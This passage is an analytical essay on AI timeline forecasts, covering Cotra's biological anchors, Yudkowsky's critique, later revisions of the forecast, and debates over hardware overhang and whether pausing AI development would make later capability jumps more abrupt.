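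The weights add up to a 90 percent chance that evolution's computation or less would be enough. Cotra argued partly that AI had already matched some evolved abilities with far less computation, and that engineers could avoid some of natural selection's waste. She added that the evolution anchor allows for a training run almost 20 orders of magnitude larger than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. Experts who doubted the methods of the day were rarely thinking about runs of that size, so their doubts were weak evidence that such a run would fail. She could accept a 25 percent chance that even evolution's computation would fall short, but did not see how anyone could defend 50 percent. None of these reasons deals directly with the possibility that Earth was lucky, so 90 percent looks high for a search that actually starts from primitive nervous systems.

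The evolution anchor has little effect on the forecast's median date. The three lowest anchors have 35 percent of the weight, and adding the medium-horizon anchor makes 65 percent, so the median falls around the medium-horizon estimate. Raising the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 would leave the median almost unchanged. The anchor mainly affects the chance that transformative AI takes until late in the century or longer. If the requirement was higher than the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive before 2100.

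To get dates, she combined the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports her results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind the research, summarized it for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He wrote that the evolution anchor alone gives about a 50 percent chance by 2100, and he called that analysis very conservative because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection.

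### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) He argued mainly that a computer and a brain can reach the same result with very different resources. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect AI to need as much computation as a brain or as evolution.

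In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the first but know almost nothing about the other two. He also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always predict AI about 30 years ahead. Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median of about 2050, fits that rule.

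Yudkowsky's essay is especially harsh about a forecast from around 2006 that put evolution's total computation at roughly 10^43 operations. He considered this a predictable overestimate because the method appealed mainly for requiring no idea of how to design a mind, and as knowledge accumulated, somebody was bound to find a method that needed less computation.

This is a strong objection to using evolution's total as a best guess, but a much weaker one to using it as an upper limit, which is supposed to be an overestimate. Karnofsky made a similar point about the whole forecast in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He quoted Cotra's statement that when one route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody may well develop such AI through "that route or any cheaper route". New methods can therefore produce transformative AI earlier than forecast without undermining the forecast's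 logic.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed that developers would almost certainly not build AI the way the model assumes. He used the model to judge which dates would be surprising, and put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent or more by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. One of his reasons was the projection that developers would be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed. Under current estimates of what hardware can eventually deliver, that projection holds only with a large gain in efficiency. A $1.2 trillion search in 2060 might reach 8 × 10^35 FLOP, close to the reduced target of 10^36 but far below 10^41.

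Yudkowsky did address upper limits for neural networks. He doubted that the networks Cotra imagined would work at any size, and he expected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would stop bringing improvement not far beyond GPT-3's level. Developers have since gone far beyond that level with large neural networks, but they also changed the designs and training methods, so this isn't an exact test of his prediction. The evolutionary route has a different kind of support, because natural selection has produced intelligence at least once. The doubts about that route concern how much luck was involved and whether a simulation would preserve what mattered.

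Karnofsky responded to Platt's law by saying that using the model did not have to lead to a 30-year forecast. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had used the same analysis to arrive at 15 years or less. He also thought Moravec's old forecasts had held up well. Yudkowsky's essay has Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010, or for 2000 to 2020 with a generous margin of error. Karnofsky considered that impressive for a prediction made in 1988, when most people thought AI was nowhere close.

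Shulman replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He argued that studies that try to separate the two attribute more of the progress to hardware, partly because much software research consists of learning to use faster machines. A model of AI progress should also include researchers and time, but it makes sense to put the most effort into modeling the input that changes most.

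A comparison of chess programs from the same debate partly supports Shulman. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old software, the budget could have been more than a thousand times smaller. But the old software could not have matched the best programs of 2015 on any practical amount of hardware. Hardware therefore looks more important than software for reaching an old standard cheaply, but less important for reaching a new one. Transformative AI is a new standard, so Yudkowsky had good reason to distrust the assumption of a steady, modest rate of algorithmic progress.

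Yudkowsky also tested that rate against history. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two or three years, researchers using only the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much computation. He found this absurd, because the methods of 2006 could barely train networks with more than a few layers.

### Doubts about the other inputs

Nostalgebraist tried different hardware assumptions in Cotra's model. With computers no cheaper than in 2020, the model gave a 34 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100. Making computation about a thousand times cheaper raised the figure to 52 percent, and the full improvement of about seven orders of magnitude raised it to 78 percent. Each order of magnitude added roughly six percentage points, about what an even spread of probability across orders of magnitude would give. The forecast for the century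 therefore depends heavily on the total fall in the price of computation, but not on any single step in it.

Nostalgebraist also noticed that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was a weaker input. She had written that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and she relied mostly on one paper about image recognition.

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra used a wide range for the computation needed but single numbers for prices, spending and algorithmic progress, which made her final range of dates too narrow. He also thought her price forecast was too optimistic. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, but one study of the previous decade had found that it halved about every 3.5 years.

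If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, computation becomes about a million times cheaper over 50 years, compared with only about 20,000 times cheaper if the price halves every 3.5 years. That difference of 1.7 orders of magnitude corresponds to about ten percentage points at the rate implied by Nostalgebraist's figures. It matters more for the evolution anchor, which developers reach late or not at all. Barnett noted that under Cotra's conservative assumptions, developers don't get very close to rerunning evolution by 2100.

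One commenter replied to Barnett that more uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, and suggested that chips made for AI might improve faster than computers in general. So far they have. Their performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, which halves the price of a given amount of computation every 21 months. But that figure covers only a few years of uneven growth, so it doesn't refute Barnett's doubts about the next 50 years.

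### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

The largest error was in algorithmic progress. The image-recognition study found that between 2012 and 2019, researchers reduced the computation needed to match an early neural network called AlexNet by a factor of 44, or by half about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, with a halving time of two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test, whereas a transformative model might require progress on several problems at once.

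Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Tom Davidson updated the model in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Alexander also reports that in 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson expected | Crox's figures from Epoch AI |
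|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The growth the forecasters expected in effective compute, 3.6, is by coincidence the same as the growth Epoch AI found in physical computation alone. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander attributes this to algorithms improving faster on hard problems at the frontier than on easy, well-studied ones, which by 2019 included matching AlexNet.

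Over six years, 3.6-fold annual growth multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, while 10.7-fold annual growth multiplies it by 1.5 million. The medium-horizon anchor was about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^23 FLOP that Alexander gives for GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020. Developers would reach it in about 2041 at the expected 3.6-fold rate and in about 2031 at the 10.7-fold rate. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's full model gave 2030.

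Some people had moved to earlier dates before this data was available. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Marius Hobbhahn adjusted her model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and arrived at a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI. According to Alexander, Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Hobbhahn also criticized the model for treating the most important growth rates as fixed numbers. Cotra's version gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

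Alexander concludes that the method was mostly sound and that one bad input spoiled the result. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees and credits Yudkowsky. It points out that multiplying rough guesses works well only if each guess is fairly close. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five, because some errors cancel. One wildly wrong guess ruins the answer, and averaging it with other estimates only hides the problem. The post's main example is the evolution anchor, which includes the computation inside individual nematodes. The post argues that this computation has no bearing on how humans evolved, so including it shows that the method was no longer grounded in reality.

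That criticism goes too far, since a blind search has to explore the unsuccessful branches too. Nematodes would be a poor basis for a best guess, but the anchor had only 10 percent of the weight and hardly affected the median. The post is more convincing on changes in method. It cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in training, only two or three times as much as GPT-4, whereas training computation had grown about a hundredfold between earlier generations. Much of the improvement came from letting models do more computation while answering a question, which Cotra's model did not include. A commenter replied that this soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, and that larger training runs therefore still explain most of the progress.

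Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was probably too late and that better methods were the likely reason. But he gave few numbers of his own, and the breakthrough he expected if deep learning proved slow hasn't been needed so far, because neural networks improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

By late 2026, leading models could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, GPT-6 Astra's training was equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is below the short-horizon anchor and more than four orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon one. Models therefore learned to do long tasks without the enormous amount of long-horizon training that Cotra thought might be necessary. However, AI had not yet changed the world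 as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which was the event Cotra was forecasting. The evidence up to 2026 shows that her growth rates were too low, but 2030 and 2052 are both still possible dates for that event.

### What early success would show about the limit

If a developer built transformative AI in 2030 with 10^30 FLOP, that amount would be known to be enough, and forecasters would no longer need the evolution estimate of 10^41 FLOP. Anyone who had predicted that AI would take more computation than evolution used would have been wrong.

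The success would still not show that an evolutionary search of 10^41 FLOP works, because training a network on human text avoids the steps that might make the search fail. One such step is the origin of a nervous system that selection can keep improving.

The success of neural networks with little computation does provide some indirect evidence about evolutionary search. If networks that differ greatly from brains can reason and plan, there are probably many workable designs for intelligence, so a search is more likely to find one. But those networks learned from people, so their success is weak evidence of how often a search would find such a design without human examples. A better test would be an evolutionary search that starts without human data and keeps producing more general abilities as its computation grows. The artificial-life experiments plateaued instead, at a tiny fraction of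 evolution's scale.

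## What happens if hardware is plentiful before the method is found

A search for a mind has to run an enormous number of candidates, nearly all of which fail. Once it succeeds, the developer needs to run only the design that works, so the same hardware can run a great many copies of it. The possible number of copies increases with the amount of computation the search took.

### How many minds the search hardware could run

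The size of this overhang is a ratio:

mind-years = C ÷ (r × 3.15 × 10^7)

where

- C is the computation that went into finding the design, in FLOP;
- r is the speed needed to run one mind in real time, in FLOP/s;
- 3.15 × 10^7 is the number of seconds in a year.

A mind-year is one mind running for one year. The table uses Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain.

| Computation to find the design (FLOP) | Mind-years on the same computation |
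|---|---|
| 9.4 × 10^26 (GPT-6 Astra's training) | 3 × 10^4 |
| 10^30 | 3 × 10^7 |
| 10^36 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 10^41 | 3 × 10^18 |

If the search took a year, the same hardware could run that many copies at once, or a tenth as many if it took ten years. The hardware for a one-year search of 10^41 FLOP could run about 400 million minds for every person alive.

Nobody knows r, the computation needed to run one mind, well, and estimates for the brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At the high end, the hardware from a one-year search of 10^30 FLOP could run only four or five minds. But for a simulation of evolution, the ratio varies less than this range suggests. If realistic neurons take a thousand times as much computation as Cotra assumed, the search and the finished mind both need a thousand times more, and the ratio stays at 3 × 10^18.

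A mind with a newly evolved design would still have to grow up, but that would take negligible computation compared with the search's 10^41 FLOP. The developer would need to raise only one mind and could then copy it. Raising it would take years unless the hardware ran it faster than real time.

The last stage of such a search would also go quickly. If the search replayed the 600 million years since the first neurons in one year, the period since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would take less than four days.

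However, even if computation kept growing 3.6-fold a year, developers would need about 20 years to get from 10^30 to 10^41 FLOP, and researchers could meanwhile try methods that need less. A method that worked at 10^35 FLOP would succeed about 11 years before developers could run the full search, and would leave an overhang of 3 × 10^12 mind-years instead of 3 × 10^18. The larger number is therefore an upper limit, which developers would reach only if every method that needs less computation had failed for decades.

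### Why a late arrival would be more abrupt

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the forecast, which Moravec and others had made in various forms, that cheap hardware would soon lead to AI. In the version in Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), computers match the brain's processing power by about 2040, human-level AI follows within 30 years, and an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, comes by 2070.

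The argument's weak step is from hardware to AI. Sandberg notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. One explanation is that research has to happen in sequence. If each experiment depends on the results of the last, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve what 1,000 people achieve in ten years.

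If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level system will need about as much computing power as any project can afford. Its owners can't run many more copies until they get more hardware, so at first the intelligence explosion goes no faster than hardware growth. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving for years after it could have run a human-level mind. Whoever finds the software can then immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. For example, if hardware were good enough in 2030 and its performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, a budget that could have run one mind in 2030 would run about 2,900 in 2050.

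Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. It is hard to make a coherent case for a late, smooth transition. He considered a sharp transition dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AI safe, and whoever was first would have a large advantage. His possible remedies were speeding up software research, developing brain emulation first, or even slowing Moore's law. He was not confident in any of them. If software research were easy to speed up, someone would probably have done it already, and emulation could be held up by neuroscience while hardware kept improving.

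The argument for a gradual early transition assumes that running the first AI takes nearly all the hardware its owners can afford. But training a neural network usually takes more computation than running it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and predicts that the number will reach many millions within a few years. So even if an AI arrives early, when developers can barely afford to train it, there could still be an overhang.

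Being able to run many copies of a new AI doesn't make its arrival abrupt if slightly weaker models were already running in similar numbers the year before. An early AI would probably have such predecessors, but a late one that depended on a single missing insight might not.

The copies may also do less work than the same number of human experts. Forethought points out that the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software reduced the computation needed.

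Whether the copies could then set off runaway progress depends on how fast research gets harder. Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers that run on a fixed amount of hardware and each write one paper a month. At first there is one AI, and it takes two papers to double its efficiency, so after two months the hardware can run two AIs.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | Result |
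|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress stays exponential |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress speeds up |

To compare this with real data, Forethought uses the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if that number is above 1. Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. These estimates make accelerating progress plausible, but they are based on human research. Much AI research also requires large experiments, which would compete with the AI copies for hardware.

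### What different writers mean by overhang

Salamon (2011) emphasized that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run AI much faster than human thought by the time someone writes the software. *Intelligence Explosion*, her 2012 paper with Luke Muehlhauser, describes a "computing overhang" as a large amount of cheap computing power available to run AI when researchers finally solve a very hard software problem.

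AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term by how much existing hardware people could divert to running many powerful AI systems when the software arrives. The alternative is that the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and therefore remains rare. The definition includes hardware that becomes available after a large training run, even if the software wasn't late. Muehlhauser and Salamon's account doesn't fit that case, because it describes cheap hardware piling up while researchers struggle with the software.

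Michael Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) uses the term more broadly, to mean that there is enough computing power for a task but the algorithms are not as good as they could be. Such an overhang can exist even when every computer is in use, because a better algorithm would let the same machines do more. Nobody can measure it until the better algorithm exists, so Hippke looked at a task where researchers had already found much better ones.

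### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It used 30 processors and 480 chips built for chess. Hippke asked how much hardware a modern program would have needed to play as well as Kasparov.

He simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine in each game. He simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of the program and against older ones, and measured playing strength with Elo ratings, the standard scale in chess. He then used old benchmarks to convert the position limits into processor speeds in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

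Stockfish's rating fell to Kasparov's 2850 on hardware running at 68 MIPS. The Intel 486 at 100 MHz, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. So with modern software, a desktop computer could have matched the champion three years before a supercomputer did. Hippke estimated the largest gap between old and new programs at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude.

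The experiment simulated the old machines and slightly overestimated their performance. In a reply to a reader, Hippke gave benchmarks for a modern AMD processor and an old Pentium. They work out to about 47 positions per second per MIPS on the AMD chip and 20 on the Pentium, although the reply swaps the two ratios. The difference would roughly halve the overhang.

The gains were also smaller on very slow computers, where no program can do much. Hippke guessed that future programs would not widen the gap beyond three orders of magnitude. Neural networks adapted less well to old hardware. The neural chess program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on a machine from that period, and some networks may not fit in an old computer's memory.

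Readers questioned how far the result applies beyond chess. One pointed out that much of the progress since Deep Blue consists of tricks specific to chess, and that the test shows an overhang existed in 1997 but not that one exists now. Other tasks could have much larger overhangs than chess, but some have none, such as adding two numbers, where the obvious method is already close to the best possible.

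The test also leaves out the computing power needed to find the better program. Stockfish's developers tuned it by playing enormous numbers of test games on volunteers' modern computers. A programmer in 1994 had a machine that could run Stockfish, but had far less computing power than was used to improve it. Much of what looks like a software gain may therefore have depended on later hardware. For the same reason, hardware that can run a human-level mind could be common for decades before anyone has enough computing power to find one.

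### Pauses in other technologies

If a technology stops advancing while its inputs keep improving, it might catch up rapidly when progress resumes. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts searched for historical cases in several hundred graphs from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries. It looked for a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back toward the old trend because of better inputs.

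The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't really resume until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years. It didn't quite reach the old trend, and then it stalled again. Few people had much reason to fund such cars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have tried a jet engine sooner, and the jump would have been smaller.

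Other cases fit less well. AI Impacts could find no consistent price data for alcohol before and after Prohibition, the US ban from 1920 to 1933. But people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. The US Navy between the world wars came up as another possible case in a discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. However, the other great powers' navies did not show the pattern, and the size of a navy depends mainly on international politics.

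AI Impacts concluded that overhangs after pauses are at least uncommon and suggested three reasons:

- Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Scientists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines that have never fully gone away.
- A ban drives away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return.
- The inputs may stop improving too if the banned technology was one of their main customers.

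This evidence is useful, but few of the cases are relevant. Most of the graphs contain no externally caused pause, so they can't show what happens after one.

The search also turned up better evidence for a different kind of overhang. The capacity of optical cables grew steadily, stalled, and then rose quickly back to its old trend. The stall happened because the next generation of cables needed three new developments to work together, while most earlier generations had needed one. AI Impacts set this case aside because no outside event had caused the pause. But it resembles the late transition that Shulman and Sandberg described, in which progress depends on a difficult insight and jumps once someone has it.

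### Would pausing AI make the next step more dangerous?

Some people concerned about AI risk use the idea of overhang to argue against pausing AI development. If governments banned progress in AI for five years while hardware kept improving, developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended. Capabilities might then jump, which would give society less time to adapt and safety researchers less time to study each new level of ability. They conclude that it is better to keep using the available hardware so that progress stays gradual.

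Recent growth rates give a rough idea of how large the jump could be. Without a pause, effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would rise about 140,000-fold in five years. If a five-year ban stopped all work on algorithms and budgets stayed flat, but chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year, the first training run after the ban could use about seven times as much computation as the last one before it. If physical computation somehow kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the increase would be about 600-fold. Effective compute would still be well below its old trend, because developers would have missed a 240-fold gain from better algorithms.

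The size of the jump therefore depends on what the ban covers. A ban only on large training runs could leave the biggest overhang, because researchers could keep improving algorithms in small experiments and companies could keep buying chips to run existing models. A pause that also limited chip production would leave a much smaller one. Sandberg asked in 2010 who would want to slow Moore's law, and finding people who would is still a practical difficulty for that kind of pause.

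A reader of AI Impacts' post objected that AI may differ from the technologies the post examined. Most of those were limited by research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts had argued that chips would improve more slowly without AI developers as customers. That effect is probably stronger now than when the post appeared, because AI has become a large part of the chip market.

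In the short run, though, hardware that companies have already ordered could keep arriving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, based on its filing to sell shares to the public. Unless companies canceled such contracts, a pause of a year or two would probably create a larger overhang for its length than AI Impacts' reasons suggest. Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does.

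In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the case for racing ahead. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual in human terms, but much too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter and faster AIs. In that case, using all the available hardware would not have prevented a sudden change. They add that training may need much more hardware than running the finished system, in which case an overhang appears as soon as training ends.

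These two points show that steady progress doesn't guarantee a gradual transition. But a pause could still enlarge the overhang, and someone who accepts both points could prefer to avoid that.

The main disagreement is about how much the extra time would help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody is close to knowing how to make AI systems reliably care about what their designers want, and that building more capable systems sooner doesn't solve this problem. They also think the research has steps that must happen in sequence, so it needs years and not just more people. Supporters of steady progress can reply that researchers learn a lot from the most capable models, and that a pause would leave them studying old ones. A pause gives researchers time to work on the important safety problems if these already appear in existing models. It helps less, and a jump afterward does more harm, if they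 appear only in much more capable systems.

The reply also accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of using the overhang argument in 2023 as an excuse to move fast and then rushing to build far more computing hardware. Building more hardware does conflict with the argument's aim of avoiding a large stock when a breakthrough comes. That is a reason to doubt Altman's use of the argument, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

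### Is there an overhang now?

There is little sign of idle AI hardware in 2026. Efficiency was rising in the spring but usage rose faster, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs. Epoch AI found in June that demand for the text that models produce seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

Running models also takes a growing share of developers' computation. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on it in 2024, or about 30 percent of the roughly $6 billion it spent on all computation, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that running models took about half of OpenAI's computation in 2025, and research and training took the rest. For Anthropic, Epoch AI puts 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for running models,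 so running models accounted for about 40 percent of the total.

The end of a training run frees only the chips that the run was using. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most of this spending goes to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. As an invented example, suppose a company uses half of its chips to run models for customers, 35 percent for experiments and 15 percent to train the next model. Moving the training chips to running models when training ends would increase the capacity for serving customers by 30 percent. Enormous numbers of copies of the finished model could still run, but mostly on hardware that was already running its predecessor.

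People could divert much more hardware from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller AI companies and other work, such as choosing what people see on social media. A developer with a much more valuable use for those chips could try to outbid their current users. That would take time and money, and the developer wouldn't necessarily control every machine that ran its models. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on computers that OpenAI does not control, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's revenue from those models after an April 2026 renegotiation.

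By AI Impacts' definition, there may already be a substantial overhang for any powerful system that needs little enough computation to run. If the world has AI chips equivalent to 66 million H100s at the end of 2026 and they run at a third of their peak speed, they will perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That would be enough to run roughly 20 million minds that each need 10^15 FLOP/s. It would be enough for about 20 billion minds under the lowest estimate of the brain's computation, and about three minds under the highest.

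An overhang in Hippke's sense almost certainly exists, because AI software is still improving quickly. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of that. It also found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

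Developers found a working method while their largest training runs were still 14 orders of magnitude short of 10^41 FLOP, and they have used nearly all the hardware they could get since then. So none of this is the overhang that an evolution-scale search would produce. In Shulman and Sandberg's terms, AI has so far developed along the early, hardware-limited path. A new method that needed far less computation could still change this suddenly, because millions of powerful chips are already in place to run it.
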